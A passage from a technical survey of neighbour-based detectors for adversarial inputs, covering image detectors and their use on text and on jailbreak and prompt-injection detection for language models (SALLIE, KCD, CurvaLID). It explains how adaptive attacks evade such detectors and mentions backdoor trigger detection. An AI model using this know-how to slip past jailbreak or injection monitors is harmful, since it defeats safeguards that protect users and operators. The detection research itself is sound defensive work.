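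The main tests are on backdoors, hidden triggers that someone plants during training to make a model misbehave. For language models, the method detected inputs containing a trigger with an AUC of at least 98%, even when the attacker had trained the model to hide the trigger's effect on its hidden representations. The evidence on adversarial examples is much more limited. Keenan and colleagues ran PGD images through a CIFAR-10 network and plotted the correlations between losses. Within each class, the adversarial images formed separate groups from the clean ones, but the attack was not designed to avoid the detector. The method also takes more computation than a single run of the network, so they suggest first using a faster detector based on hidden representations and applying theirs only to the inputs it flags. Their method would then never check an adversarial input that the first detector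 missed.

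## A graph neural network over the neighbours: the latent neighborhood graph

DkNN, LID and NNIF each reduce an input's neighbourhood to numbers that researchers chose in advance, such as label counts, distances or ranks. In the latent neighborhood graph (LNG) method, a neural network learns which features of the neighbourhood to use. The method links stored clean and adversarial examples near the input into a graph, and trains a graph neural network to tell the graphs of clean inputs from those of attacked ones. In 2021, Abusnaina, Wu and colleagues reported in *Adversarial Example Detection Using Latent Neighborhood Graph* that LNG beat four other detectors on nearly every attack they tried. Their test against an attacker who knows about the detector gives much weaker evidence that it works.

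### How a graph neural network works

A graph is a set of nodes, some of which are connected by edges. In a graph neural network, each node holds a list of numbers, and each layer updates a node's list by combining it with the lists of the nodes it is connected to.

Suppose a graph's nodes are an input X and two neighbours, A and B. Edges connect X to A and X to B, but not A to B. To keep the arithmetic short, each node holds one number instead of a list, and each layer replaces that number with the average of itself and the connected nodes' numbers.

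| Node | Connected to | Start | After one layer | After two layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | A and B | 1 | 3 | 2.67 |
| A | X | 2 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| B | X | 6 | 3.5 | 3.25 |

A's number depends on B's only after two layers, because B's number has to reach A through X. A real layer also multiplies the lists by learned weights and applies a nonlinear function, so training determines what the nodes pass on.

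Plain averaging treats A and B as equally important to X. Graph attention uses a weighted average instead. For every node j that feeds into node i, including i itself, a small learned function looks at both lists and produces a score e_ij. The softmax function turns the scores into weights:

weight of j for i = exp(e_ij) / sum over k of exp(e_ik)

If the scores for X are 0 for itself, 0 for A and 2 for B, the weights are about 0.11, 0.11 and 0.79, and X's new number is about 5.0 instead of 3. The scores depend on the nodes' values, so the same trained network can give a neighbour a large weight in one graph and a small weight in another. Ordinary layers at the end turn the updated lists into a single classification of the whole graph.

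### Building the graph

LNG works on the embedding alone, which spares it DkNN's search at every layer. It handles an input as follows:

1. Before any input arrives, the defender sets aside a reference set of images, picks an attack and makes an adversarial copy of every image. The reference set then holds equal numbers of clean and adversarial examples.
2. LNG computes the input's embedding and finds the 5 nearest reference examples by Euclidean distance. It then finds the 5 nearest examples of each of those. This gives at most 30 neighbours, and fewer if the searches overlap.
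3. It connects the input to every neighbour. For each pair of neighbours i and j at distance d(i, j), it computes A_ij = 1 / (1 + exp(−t · d(i, j) + θ)) and draws an edge if A_ij reaches a cut-off. LNG learns t and θ together with the graph network, and the defender picks the cut-off on validation data.
4. A network with four graph attention layers, followed by two ordinary layers, takes the embeddings and the edges and labels the graph clean or adversarial.

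Searching in two hops helps when the data lie on a curved surface. Two points on a rolled-up sheet can be close in a straight line but far apart along the sheet. Short hops between neighbours tend to follow the sheet.

The edges join examples that lie close together, so t must be negative in the formula. With t = −2 and θ = −6, for example, A_ij is 0.98 at a distance of 1, 0.5 at 3 and 0.02 at 5, so a cut-off of 0.5 connects every pair closer than 3. Because A_ij falls with distance, t, θ and the cut-off together set a single distance limit.

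The graph network receives no class labels and no indication of which neighbours are adversarial, so it has to learn what an adversarial neighbourhood looks like from the neighbours' positions.

### What the edges add

Suppose an input has two neighbours, each at a distance of 1. They may be 0.2 apart, on the same side of the input, or 2 apart, on opposite sides. Their distances from the input are the same in both cases, so the LID estimate is the same, and so is a neighbour vote if the labels are also the same in both cases. With a distance limit of 0.5, LNG connects the two neighbours only when they are on the same side, so the graph can distinguish an input at the edge of a cluster from one between two clusters.

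The edges add no information, however, since the distances can be computed from the embeddings. They change how the network mixes the neighbours. Abusnaina and colleagues measured how much this matters by training detectors on graphs with different edges and by removing the adversarial examples from the reference set. The table gives the AUC.

| Dataset | Version | FGSM | PGD | CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
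| CIFAR-10 | No edges | 99.72% | 87.21% | 87.53% |
| CIFAR-10 | Every pair connected | 99.83% | 87.72% | 90.67% |
| CIFAR-10 | LNG | 99.88% | 91.39% | 89.74% |
| CIFAR-10 | LNG, clean references only | 99.24% | 85.62% | 89.91% |
| ImageNet | No edges | 99.70% | 98.51% | 77.42% |
| ImageNet | Every pair connected | 99.66% | 98.35% | 79.74% |
| ImageNet | LNG | 99.53% | 98.42% | 86.05% |
| ImageNet | LNG, clean references only | 99.40% | 94.98% | 81.24% |

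The detector keeps most of its performance without any edges. The learned edges help clearly against CW on ImageNet, where they add almost nine points, and against PGD on CIFAR-10, where they add four. In the other four cases they add about two points or less, or slightly reduce performance. Against CW on CIFAR-10, a graph that connects the input to its neighbours but not the neighbours to each other did better than LNG, at 91.51%. The adversarial references help about as much as the edges.

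### Six attacks on three datasets

The experiments used CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-110 (93.41% accuracy on clean images), ImageNet with a DenseNet-121 (75%), and STL-10, a ten-class photograph collection with few labelled images, with a ResNet-20 (82.30%). The reference sets started with 5,000, 40,000 and 1,000 clean images respectively, and the researchers then removed the images that the classifier got wrong.

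The six attacks, all untargeted, were FGSM, PGD, an L∞ version of CW, AutoAttack, Square, and the boundary attack. Square changes random square patches of the image and uses only the network's outputs, and the boundary attack needs only the predicted label. For each attack, the researchers looked for the smallest budget that fooled the network more than half the time. The budgets ranged from 0.02 for PGD to 0.10 for CW and the boundary attack, with AutoAttack and Square at 8/255 (about 0.03).

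The baselines were DkNN, LID, a neighbour vote at the embedding alone, and a 2019 detector by Hu and colleagues. Hu's detector adds noise to the input and counts how many steps an attack needs to change the input's label. The table gives the AUC. In the rows marked "trained on CW", LNG was not trained on the other attacks. The researchers ran out of memory for AutoAttack and Square on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Detector | FGSM | PGD | CW | AutoAttack | Square | Boundary |
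|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | DkNN | 61.50% | 51.18% | 61.46% | 52.11% | 59.51% | 70.11% |
| CIFAR-10 | LID | 73.56% | 67.95% | 55.60% | 56.25% | 85.93% | 99.48% |
| CIFAR-10 | Hu and colleagues | 84.44% | 58.55% | 90.99% | 53.54% | 95.83% | 90.71% |
| CIFAR-10 | LNG | 99.88% | 91.39% | 89.74% | 84.03% | 98.82% | 99.98% |
| CIFAR-10 | LNG, trained on CW | 98.51% | 63.14% | – | 58.47% | 94.71% | 99.92% |
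| ImageNet | DkNN | 89.20% | 78.00% | 68.80% | – | – | 76.80% |
| ImageNet | LID | 99.26% | 98.14% | 58.75% | – | – | 100% |
| ImageNet | Hu and colleagues | 72.59% | 86.00% | 80.82% | – | – | 63.20% |
| ImageNet | LNG | 99.53% | 98.42% | 86.05% | – | – | 100% |
| ImageNet | LNG, trained on CW | 96.85% | 89.61% | – | – | – | 99.93% |
| STL-10 | DkNN | 60.66% | 59.33% | 57.49% | 60.77% | 50.10% | 62.93% |
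| STL-10 | LID | 80.84% | 74.12% | 60.87% | 73.44% | 73.78% | 99.86% |
| STL-10 | Hu and colleagues | 57.86% | 86.45% | 81.07% | 64.01% | 80.64% | 59.74% |
| STL-10 | LNG | 99.40% | 99.35% | 93.95% | 99.37% | 82.20% | 100% |
| STL-10 | LNG, trained on CW | 88.08% | 69.20% | – | 68.49% | 90.32% | 100% |

When LNG was trained on the attack it was tested on, it had the highest AUC in 14 of the 16 comparisons and tied for the highest in one. The embedding-only vote never got above 76%. But the baselines did far worse here than in other experiments. In the NNIF comparison on CIFAR-10, DkNN scored about 36 points higher against PGD, and LID about 42 points higher against CW. The networks, budgets and versions of CW all differ, so both sets of figures could be right, but LNG's lead may be partly due to the set-up.

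Abusnaina and colleagues write that LNG can detect small changes made by attacks it has not seen. Their results only partly support this. PGD had the smallest budget, and on CIFAR-10 the detector trained on CW scored 63.14% against it and 58.47% against AutoAttack, both close to guessing. It did well against FGSM and the boundary attack, which had larger budgets, and against Square. On STL-10, Hu's detector beat LNG on PGD by 17 points. LNG also detected Square better there after training on CW (90.32%) than after training on Square itself (82.20%), which suggests that results with a reference set of 1,000 images depend a good deal on chance.

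Small changes from a known attack are easier to detect. On CIFAR-10, at every FGSM budget from 0.01 to 0.10, the latent neighborhood graph (LNG) beat two ordinary neural networks trained to detect adversarial images without using neighbours.

### What the "white-box" attacker knew

Abusnaina and colleagues use "gray-box" for an attacker who knows the classifier's parameters but not that a detector is in use. Carlini and Wagner call this a zero-knowledge attacker. All the results above assume this attacker, though the boundary attack uses even less information, only the classifier's predictions.

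Their "white-box" attacker knows each step of LNG and has the complete training and reference sets, but lacks the detector's parameters. Carlini and Wagner would call this limited knowledge, with more data than they assumed. The attack changes the CW objective and looks for an image x′ that minimises

‖x′ − x‖² + c · (ℓ_cw(x′) − sum over v of ‖φ(x′) − φ(v)‖),

where φ is the embedding and v runs over the adversarial examples among the input's current neighbours. The attack rebuilds the graph at every step. The idea is that a graph made up only of clean examples will probably pass as clean, so the attack pushes the image away from its adversarial neighbours.

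| Dataset | LNG, ordinary CW | LNG, "white-box" CW | Hu and colleagues, ordinary CW | Hu and colleagues, "white-box" CW |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 89.74% | 84.38% | 90.99% | 78.33% |
| ImageNet | 86.05% | 86.49% | 80.82% | 80.44% |
| STL-10 | 93.95% | 91.13% | 81.07% | 63.33% |

The attack was designed for LNG, but on CIFAR-10 and STL-10 it harmed Hu's detector more than LNG. On ImageNet it made detection slightly easier for LNG. Both results suggest that the attack was poorly targeted.

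The attack's objective has no term that lowers the detector's output or draws the image towards clean examples of the wrong class. The image can therefore get away from its adversarial neighbours by moving into an empty region, where its graph may look just as odd. The attacker had the training and reference sets, so it could have made a stronger attack by training its own copy of the graph network, leaving the edges as the smooth values A_ij instead of cutting them off, and searching for an image that this copy accepts. The test is only partly adaptive, because the attack responds to the idea behind LNG but doesn't target its score.

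LNG also depends on the input only through its embedding, so a feature adversary that copied the embedding of a real dog image would get the same graph and the same verdict as that image.

Even if the 84.38% on CIFAR-10 is accurate, the detector is weak. If its scores for clean and adversarial inputs were normally distributed with equal variance, it would catch about 18% of attacks at a false positive rate of 1%.

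### An input as its own neighbourhood

DkNN, LID, NNIF and LNG all compare an input with stored examples. In *Be Your Own Neighborhood*, He, Yang and colleagues (2024) criticise this search mainly for the resources it needs, especially in DkNN. They also argue that LNG generalises badly to new attacks because it depends on the adversarial examples in its reference set, which is consistent with LNG's CIFAR-10 results on PGD and AutoAttack. They write that adaptive attacks can bypass both DkNN and LNG, but they offer no experiment for LNG, whose code is not public.

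Their own detector, BEYOND, needs no stored examples. It makes 50 copies of the input by flipping it, cropping it, shifting its colours and turning it grey, and treats these copies as the neighbours. It compares them using SimSiam, a self-supervised model trained without labels to give differently altered copies of one image nearly the same representation. A small classification layer on top, trained with labels, also predicts the object's class.

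BEYOND then computes two signals:

- Label consistency is the number of copies to which the self-supervised model gives the label that the protected classifier gave the original image.
- Representation similarity compares the original's representation with that of each copy by cosine similarity, and counts how many copies fall below a set limit.

BEYOND flags the input if too few labels match or too many copies look dissimilar. (The paper's pseudocode reverses the second condition, apparently by mistake.) The defender sets the thresholds on clean images, so BEYOND needs no adversarial examples.

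Suppose an attacker alters an image of a cat so that the classifier labels it "dog". If the self-supervised model still labels 44 of the 50 copies "cat", label consistency is at most 6 and the detector flags the image. This signal comes partly from comparing the classifier with a second network, and it is only as good as that network. On ImageNet, the self-supervised model labels 68.30% of clean images correctly and the classifier 80.86%, so some clean images will have low consistency too.

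BEYOND did very well against attackers who didn't know about it. With the same classifier and budgets as in the LNG experiments, its AUC on CIFAR-10 was at least 98.89% against FGSM, PGD, CW, AutoAttack and Square. On ImageNet, its AUC was 97.59% against FGSM, 96.26% against PGD and 95.46% against CW. LNG did slightly better against FGSM and PGD on ImageNet when it had been trained on those attacks.

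He and colleagues also give BEYOND's detection rates at fixed false positive rates. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 8/255, it caught 82.80% of PGD images at a false positive rate of 5% and 69.50% at 3%. For a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, it caught 61.05% of FGSM images at 5% and 51.74% at 3%. They give no figure for 1%, but judging by the trend, it would probably be considerably lower.

The claim about computational overhead is harder to assess because the timings for LNG differ. He et al. report 1.12 seconds per image for BEYOND and 9.22 seconds for LNG, but Abusnaina et al. had measured 1.55 seconds for LNG. Different hardware may explain some of the gap. BEYOND also does about 2.5 times as much arithmetic as LNG and has about 2.5 times as many parameters. He et al. multiply time, arithmetic and parameters to get an overall overhead of 16.5 for BEYOND and 20.5 for LNG. With the timing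 from Abusnaina et al., LNG's overhead would be about 3.7.

### Adaptive attacks on BEYOND

BEYOND's adaptive tests are considerably more thorough than LNG's. The attacker knows the detection method and the parameters of both networks, and tries at once to make the classifier give the target label, make the self-supervised model give the copies that label too, and keep the copies similar to the altered image. Since BEYOND always makes its copies with the same random seed, the attacker can average the gradient over the same copies that the detector will use.

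He and colleagues argue that these goals conflict because changing the copies' labels requires a large change to the image, while keeping the representations similar requires a small one, so the gradients partly cancel. Their plots show that this cancellation shrinks as the budget grows.

The conflict can't be fundamental, because a real photograph of a dog meets all three goals at once. It comes from the difficulty of finding such an image within a small perturbation budget. The experiments are consistent with this, since the attack breaks BEYOND completely at budgets above 16/255. When He's group varied the weight on similarity, the most effective setting cut the AUC, which would be 50% for guessing, to 63.91% on CIFAR-10 and 88.49% on CIFAR-100.

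They also used Orthogonal-PGD, an attack designed to evade detectors while fooling the classifier. Its "orthogonal" version removes the part of each goal's gradient that would interfere with the other goal, and its "selection" version works on either the classifier or the detector at each step. The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at a false positive rate of 5%. Robust accuracy is the share of attacked images that the classifier labels correctly or the detector flags.

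| L∞ budget | Attack version | BEYOND | BEYOND with an adversarially trained classifier | Best other detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | Orthogonal | 88.38% | 96.30% | 62.60% |
| 0.01 | Selection | 79.63% | 95.80% | 17.00% |
| 8/255 | Orthogonal | 13.80% | 94.50% | 0.00% |
| 8/255 | Selection | 8.04% | 91.50% | 0.40% |

A budget of 0.01 is less than three brightness levels out of 255. On an ordinary classifier, BEYOND is not robust at 8/255, the usual budget for CIFAR-10. It fails on at least 86% of attacked images, while its rivals fail on practically all of them.

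The results with an adversarially trained classifier look much stronger, but one comparison casts doubt on them. Four such classifiers combined with BEYOND had a robust accuracy of 81.3% to 84.4% under AutoAttack, which ignores the detector. If the set-ups are comparable, the adaptive attack did less damage than AutoAttack even though it took the detector into account, as happened in the first adaptive test of DkNN. A better-tuned adaptive attack would then lower the figures in the table to the AutoAttack level or below.

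### Graphs of the network's own computation

Some detectors classify graphs whose nodes are parts of the classifier rather than neighbours. The edges show how those parts interact while the classifier processes one input. These detectors use the same tools as LNG but assume instead that an attack disturbs how activity flows through the network.

Nwaigwe, Carboni and colleagues (2023), in *Graph-based methods coupled with specific distributional distances for adversarial attack detection*, build a graph of the network's units and connections using layer-wise relevance propagation, which works backwards from the output and divides the credit for a prediction among the connections that contributed to it. They keep the 1% of connections with the most credit and compute simple statistics on the remaining graph, such as each unit's degree, defined as its outgoing connections minus its incoming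 ones. A logistic regression then uses these statistics to classify the input as adversarial or not.

On CIFAR-10 with a VGG19 network, a test based on the degrees correctly identified 99.92% of clean images and 99.73% of PGD images, but only 4.20% of CW images. A second test, which compares the degrees with their typical values on clean and on adversarial images, did much better on CW, with an AUC of 97.36%.

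Nwaigwe and colleagues did not run an adaptive attack. They argue that one would be very difficult because the step that discards 99% of the connections has no gradient. This argument is weak, because DkNN's vote has no gradient either, and Sitawarin and Wagner got past it with a smooth approximation. *Topological safeguard for evasion attack interpreting the neural networks' behavior* (2024) also classifies one graph per image, with an accuracy of 92.19% on a mixture of attacks.

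*NeuroTrace* (Ben Hmida and Khan, 2026) keeps more of the computation in its graph. Each node is a channel or a unit whose activation exceeds a threshold, and each edge carries the learned weight between two nodes. For a ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10, a typical graph has 2,330 nodes and about 109,000 edges. A graph neural network classifies each graph. When the detector was trained and tested on the same attack, its AUC was at least 99.45% for all six attacks on CIFAR-10, and it caught 89% to 99% of the adversarial images at a false positive rate of 1%. The AUCs were still above 99.7% when it was trained only on attacks that use gradients and tested on attacks that don't, or the reverse.

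However, these attacks had an L∞ budget of up to 0.3, roughly ten times the usual one for CIFAR-10, and such large changes should be easy to spot. Ben Hmida and Khan say they have not tested an attacker who tries to evade the detector. Extracting a graph is also slow, at 16 to 21 seconds per CIFAR-10 image in their measurements, although another part of the paper gives 15 to 25 milliseconds.

*GraphRectify* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) addresses what happens when an engineer replaces the classifier that a hidden-layer detector was built for. The detector stops working because the new network's representations mean something different. In the paper's tests, moving a detector to a new network unchanged gave an average AUC of 29.9%, far below the 50% expected from guessing.

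GraphRectify represents four stages of the classifier as four nodes and weights each edge by how similar the two stages' features are. To move the detector to a new network, it freezes the part that reads the graph and trains a small adapter to correct the new network's nodes, guided by the old network's nodes for the same image. Across three datasets and three pairs of networks, this gave an average AUC of 87.7%, compared with 84.0% for a detector trained from scratch on the new network. With only 1% of the training data, training from scratch did better, at 78.9% against 76.4%. The method also requires the old classifier to keep running alongside the new one.

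All these figures come from attacks designed with knowledge of the detector. Within a budget of 8/255, each attack raises the classifier's error while making the detector less likely to flag the input. LNG's "white-box" test left out this second objective. The attacks cut the classifier's accuracy to about 9%.

These attacks may be weaker than they could be. GraphRectify's AUC was 83.6% against FGSM, which takes one step, and 91.2% against the strongest iterative attack, which takes 100 steps towards the same objective. A longer search should evade the detector at least as well as a single step. The likely cause is that the attack gives fooling the classifier and evading the detector a fixed, equal weight. Once the classifier is wrong, the search can keep improving its objective by making the classifier more confidently wrong instead of evading the detector. Vashagh and Razavi-Far did not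 try other weights.

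## Neighbour tests on text classifiers and language models

Researchers designed DkNN, LID and NNIF for images and later tried all three on text. They have used neighbour searches on text for two problems. In the first, an attacker changes some words or letters of an ordinary text so that a classifier mislabels it, as with altered images. In the second, someone writes a prompt, known as a jailbreak, that gets a language model to do what its developers trained it to refuse. A jailbreak need not be a small change to an existing text, so success on one problem is little evidence of success on the other.

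### Words instead of pixels

An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't change a word by an arbitrarily small amount, so they have to misspell it, replace it or rephrase the sentence. *Detecting Textual Adversarial Examples Based on Distributional Characteristics of Data Representations* (Liu, Dras and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a positive film review in which "magnificent" becomes "mgnificent" or "opulent". This change and similar changes to other words make a classifier label the review negative.

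Text has no direct equivalent of the perturbation budget ε, so researchers limit the number of changes. Liu and colleagues allowed up to 256 character-level changes to film reviews that average 262 words, and up to 128 changes to texts that average 34 words. These limits hardly constrain the attacker, and some of the altered texts are visibly garbled.

Differences in text length also make neighbour searches difficult. A neighbour search compares lists of numbers of the same size, but a language model splits a text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and produces a separate list for each one at every layer. The detector must reduce these to one list per text. In BERT, each token can take in information from the tokens on both sides of it, so the detector can use the first token's list to represent the whole text. Chatbots usually run on models in which tokens take in information only from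 earlier tokens, so only the last token's list reflects the whole prompt.

### Label agreement as an explanation

Wallace, Feng and Boyd-Graber (2018), in *Interpreting Neural Networks With Nearest Neighbors*, applied DkNN to text to explain predictions. One of their networks reads a sentence word by word and uses its final state as the representation. The other scans for short phrases and keeps the strongest response to each pattern. With 75 neighbours per layer, replacing the softmax output with a neighbour vote changed accuracy by at most 0.4 points on any of six tasks.

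To find out which words mattered, they removed one word at a time and measured how far label agreement fell. On film-review sentences averaging 20 words, this picked out an average of 3.65 words per sentence, compared with 5.79 when they used the softmax probability. Label agreement also handled context better. They inserted "terribly" before words of praise in 66 positive sentences and ranked each sentence's words from most negative (1) to most positive. The average rank of "terribly" was 1.68 by softmax probability and 7.9 by label agreement.

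The neighbours were less helpful than in Papernot and McDaniel's image experiments. Wallace and colleagues found no training sentences that explained a prediction in a way people could understand. They ran no attacks, but argued that their method is robust because a small change can hardly replace the neighbours at every layer. Sitawarin and Wagner's attacks on images later undermined this argument.

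### LID and distances from several models

To test detection directly, Liu and colleagues trained BERT on two tasks: labelling IMDB film reviews as positive or negative, and deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither (MultiNLI). In three separate attacks on the texts that BERT had labelled correctly, they introduced typing errors, replaced words with synonyms, and rephrased the text by translating it into other languages and back.

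Their LID detector follows the image version. It computes one estimate from the first token's representation at each of BERT's 12 layers and combines the estimates with a logistic regression. A second detector, MDRE (multi-distance representation ensemble), measures the distance from a text to the nearest training text with the same predicted label. It does this in four language models (BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and BART) and combines the four distances with another logistic regression. As with kernel density, an input far from real members of its predicted class is suspicious.

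The table gives detection accuracy on equal numbers of clean and altered texts, so random guessing would score 50%. DISP, an existing method, predicts which words an attacker has changed and repairs them. FGWS replaces rare words with common synonyms and checks whether the classifier's confidence changes.

| Detector | IMDB, typing errors | IMDB, synonyms | IMDB, rephrasing | MultiNLI, typing errors | MultiNLI, synonyms | MultiNLI, rephrasing |
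|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LID | 91.4% | 84.1% | 90.9% | 73.3% | 58.5% | 61.5% |
| MDRE | 91.9% | 75.6% | 95.1% | 70.2% | 63.2% | 68.1% |
| DISP | 89.4% | 77.1% | – | 75.0% | 61.4% | – |
| FGWS | – | 79.6% | – | – | 61.3% | – |

One of the neighbour methods came first in five of the six columns. But the results on MultiNLI are weak, and synonym substitutions there are almost undetectable. The comparison with DISP is also loose, because DISP does not flag inputs as adversarial. Liu and colleagues counted DISP as successful when the repaired text got the label that BERT had given the text before the attack. A real defender would not know that label.

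Some of their other measurements suggest a much simpler detector, which flags every review on which BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, disagree. RoBERTa correctly labelled 86% of the reviews with typing errors and 87% of those with synonyms, although all of these had fooled BERT. It also correctly labelled 95% of clean test reviews. IMDB has only two classes, so RoBERTa disagrees with BERT whenever it is right about an altered review. The detector would therefore be right about 91% of the time on both attacks, if RoBERTa does as well on these clean reviews as on the rest. That matches the neighbour methods on typing errors and clearly beats them on synonyms. The detector would do badly on rephrased reviews, because RoBERTa got only 32% of them right.

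A second copy of BERT, trained with a different random seed, correctly labelled 70% of the reviews altered with synonyms. Most of these attacks had therefore found a weakness of one particular network, probably because the search stopped as soon as the label changed. On images, LID was also best at detecting low-confidence examples like these. Liu and colleagues did not test attacks that continue after the label changes.

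### Influential training texts

Tonni and Dras (2023) adapted NNIF to text in *What Learned Representations and Influence Functions Can Tell Us About Adversarial Examples*. They used the same two tasks and BERT design, but left out the rephrasing attack. Their detector works as it does for images, using the distances and ranks of the 500 most helpful and 500 most harmful training examples for each text.

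To save computation, Tonni and Dras calculated influence scores for a random sample of 6,000 training texts. This was 30% of the IMDB training set but only about 2% of MultiNLI's. They also limited every detector to 10,000 texts, half of them altered, for both training and testing. They re-ran the older methods under this limit, except for DISP, whose figures they took from the earlier paper. The table again gives accuracy.

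| Detector | IMDB, typing errors | IMDB, synonyms | MultiNLI, typing errors | MultiNLI, synonyms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNIF | 100% | 89.9% | 74.5% | 73.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 91.7% | 81.5% | 69.7% | 62.1% |
| MDRE | 84.6% | 70.3% | 68.7% | 62.3% |
| LID | 81.4% | 67.5% | 70.4% | 58.4% |
| DISP | 89.4% | 77.1% | 75.0% | 61.4% |

NNIF was the best detector in three of the four columns and half a point behind DISP in the fourth. Its clearest gain was on MultiNLI synonyms, where the next-best method, which is not in the table, reached 69.7%. On IMDB synonyms it was only about a point ahead of a method that votes over randomly reworded copies of the text.

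LID's accuracy on IMDB synonyms was 17 points lower than in the earlier paper. Tonni and Dras attribute a similar drop in MDRE's scores to the smaller amount of training data. The results on MultiNLI synonyms fit this explanation, since the earlier experiment there already had fewer than 10,000 texts and both detectors scored almost the same as before. But a logistic regression with 12 inputs should not need tens of thousands of examples, so LID's original score may have been less stable than it looked.

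Tonni and Dras also examined whether influence or distance contributes more. For 1,000 pairs of original and altered texts, they plotted in two dimensions the training examples that each method selected. They then trained a classifier to separate the examples selected for the original from those selected for its altered copy. With influential examples, accuracy was 69% and 78% for the two IMDB attacks, and 64% and 56% for the two MultiNLI attacks. With nearest neighbours, it was about 56% in all four cases. They conclude that influence contributes especially strongly.

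The change in predicted label may explain part of this gap. An altered review has the opposite predicted label to its original, and the most helpful examples for a "negative" prediction are probably mostly negative reviews. If so, the two sets would also separate for two clean reviews with different labels. Comparing altered reviews with clean reviews that have the same predicted label would test this.

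Both papers report accuracy rather than the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate, and in both, each detector was tested on the attack it was trained on.

### Prompts that resemble known attacks

A jailbreak often has no clean original. Detectors therefore compare a prompt with collections of harmless and malicious prompts, and the neighbours are labelled "harmless" or "malicious" instead of with a classifier's classes. Prompt injection, a related attack, hides instructions in material that a model reads, such as a web page, to override the operator's instructions.

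A detector can store only harmless prompts and flag anything far from them. *Rethinking Jailbreak Detection of Large Vision Language Models with Representational Contrastive Scoring* (2025) tried this with LLaVA, a model that reads text and images. It used the distance to the three nearest of only 414 stored examples at a middle layer. The AUC was 96.4%, and a version using Mahalanobis distance reached 99.4%. But the harmless test prompts came from the same collection as the stored ones, while the attacks came from three others, so a detector could score well by recognising the collection. The paper warns that detectors trained only on harmless prompts tend to flag unfamiliar kinds of legitimate prompts.

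Its remedy, KCD (k-nearest contrastive detection), also stores malicious prompts. It takes the last token's representation at one layer, shrinks it to 256 numbers with a small trained network, and computes

score = (distance to the 50th-nearest harmless prompt) − (distance to the 50th-nearest malicious prompt).

A high score means the prompt is closer to the malicious prompts than to the harmless ones. Suppose a harmless question in a rare dialect is at distance 0.9 from its 50th-nearest harmless prompt and 1.1 from its 50th-nearest malicious one. A detector that flags anything more than 0.6 from harmless prompts would flag the question, but KCD would give it a score of −0.2 and let it through if the threshold is zero.

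### SALLIE: the share of malicious neighbours

Azov, Rivlin and Shtar (2026) built SALLIE, the detector most similar to DkNN. They ran about 45,000 harmless and 20,000 malicious prompts through a model and stored the last token's representation at each layer. For a new prompt, SALLIE finds the nearest stored prompts at each layer by cosine similarity, computes the share that are malicious, and averages the shares over a range of layers. If the average reaches a threshold, SALLIE flags the prompt before the model generates any output.

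SALLIE's best settings for text prompts to Phi-3.5, a small open model, were 5 neighbours per layer, the first 16 layers and a threshold of 0.65. With these settings, it checks 80 neighbours and flags the prompt if at least 52 are malicious. Unlike DkNN, it needs examples of attacks, and a separate validation set determines its settings.

Azov and colleagues also tested two other small models, Gemma-3 and SmolVLM2, and compared SALLIE with KCD and with GPT-4.1 Mini, which they asked to judge each prompt directly. They set the thresholds of the neighbour-based detectors to flag at most 0.1% of harmless validation prompts. The image attacks include malicious text displayed in a picture. The table shows the results on the test set.

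| Detector | Missed text jailbreaks | Missed text injections | Missed image jailbreaks | Missed image injections | False positives, text | False positives, images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SALLIE, Phi-3.5 | 39% | 32% | 0% | 0% | 0.5% | 11% |
| SALLIE, Gemma-3 | 20% | 25% | 24% | 32% | 6% | 0% |
| SALLIE, SmolVLM2 | 30% | 76% | 100% | 59% | 0.2% | 0% |
| KCD, Phi-3.5 | 17% | 0% | 1% | 1% | 32% | 9% |
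| KCD, Gemma-3 | 31% | 31% | 0% | 15% | 4% | 34% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 7% | 1% | 33% | 23% | 0% | 0.2% |

The most worrying results are the false positive rates, which were 60 times the limit set in validation for Gemma-3 on text and more than 100 times the limit for Phi-3.5 on images. Some of the test prompts came from different sources than the validation prompts, as they would in real use. Keeping settings chosen for several models and readjusting only the threshold eliminated false positives for Phi-3.5 on images and caught nearly every attack.

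Average results also hide complete failures on some collections. On Gemma-3, SALLIE caught about 99% of the image injections from one collection and none of the 140 from another, while on Phi-3.5 it caught all the injections in both. Averaging over all tokens instead of using the last one raised the false positive rate on text above 80%, although on Gemma-3 it caught most of the 140 injections that SALLIE had missed when using the last token.

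### CurvaLID: dimension and curvature of prompts

*CurvaLID* (Yung, Huang and colleagues, 2025) applied LID to prompts. It first estimated LID for each word, using the other words of the same prompt as neighbours. The average was about 10 for both harmless and adversarial prompts. The nearest neighbours were mostly punctuation and words like "the", which reveal little about the prompt.

They then represented each whole prompt by the penultimate layer of a small separate network, not by a layer of the language model under protection. They had trained this network to tell which of four collections a harmless prompt came from. Their LID estimate divides the average distance to the neighbours by the gap between that average and the distance to the farthest one. The paper's formula also multiplies by k, which only changes the scale. Without that factor, neighbours at distances 1, 2, 3 and 4 give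 2.5/1.5 = 1.7, and neighbours at 3.4, 3.6, 3.8 and 4.0 give 12.3. Ma and colleagues' estimator gives almost the same values.

A second measure, TextCurv, follows the prompt from word to word. For two consecutive word representations u and v at an angle θ,

TextCurv = θ / (1/‖u‖ + 1/‖v‖).

TextCurv is large when the direction changes sharply between words with long vectors. Yung and colleagues take words with longer vectors to carry more meaning. A small neural network classifies each prompt from its LID and its average TextCurv at two layers.

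CurvaLID detected every adversarial prompt in a test on 1,200 harmless and 1,319 adversarial prompts, and wrongly flagged 1.6% of the harmless ones. The average LID was 19.5 for adversarial prompts and 3.5 for harmless ones, and LID alone gave an accuracy of about 95%. When Yung and colleagues replaced the final classifier with methods that need no adversarial examples, accuracy fell to about 91%.

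The experiment mixes the two problems. Most of its adversarial prompts are jailbreaks, including harmful requests to which an attack has added a string of characters. The rest are maths problems that an attack has modified, but the harmless set doesn't contain the original problems. The result therefore shows that CurvaLID can tell eight collections apart by type, but not whether it can detect the modification itself. Accuracy was still 98.2% when two of the harmless collections were used for training and the other two for testing, which is some evidence that CurvaLID doesn't merely recognise familiar collections.

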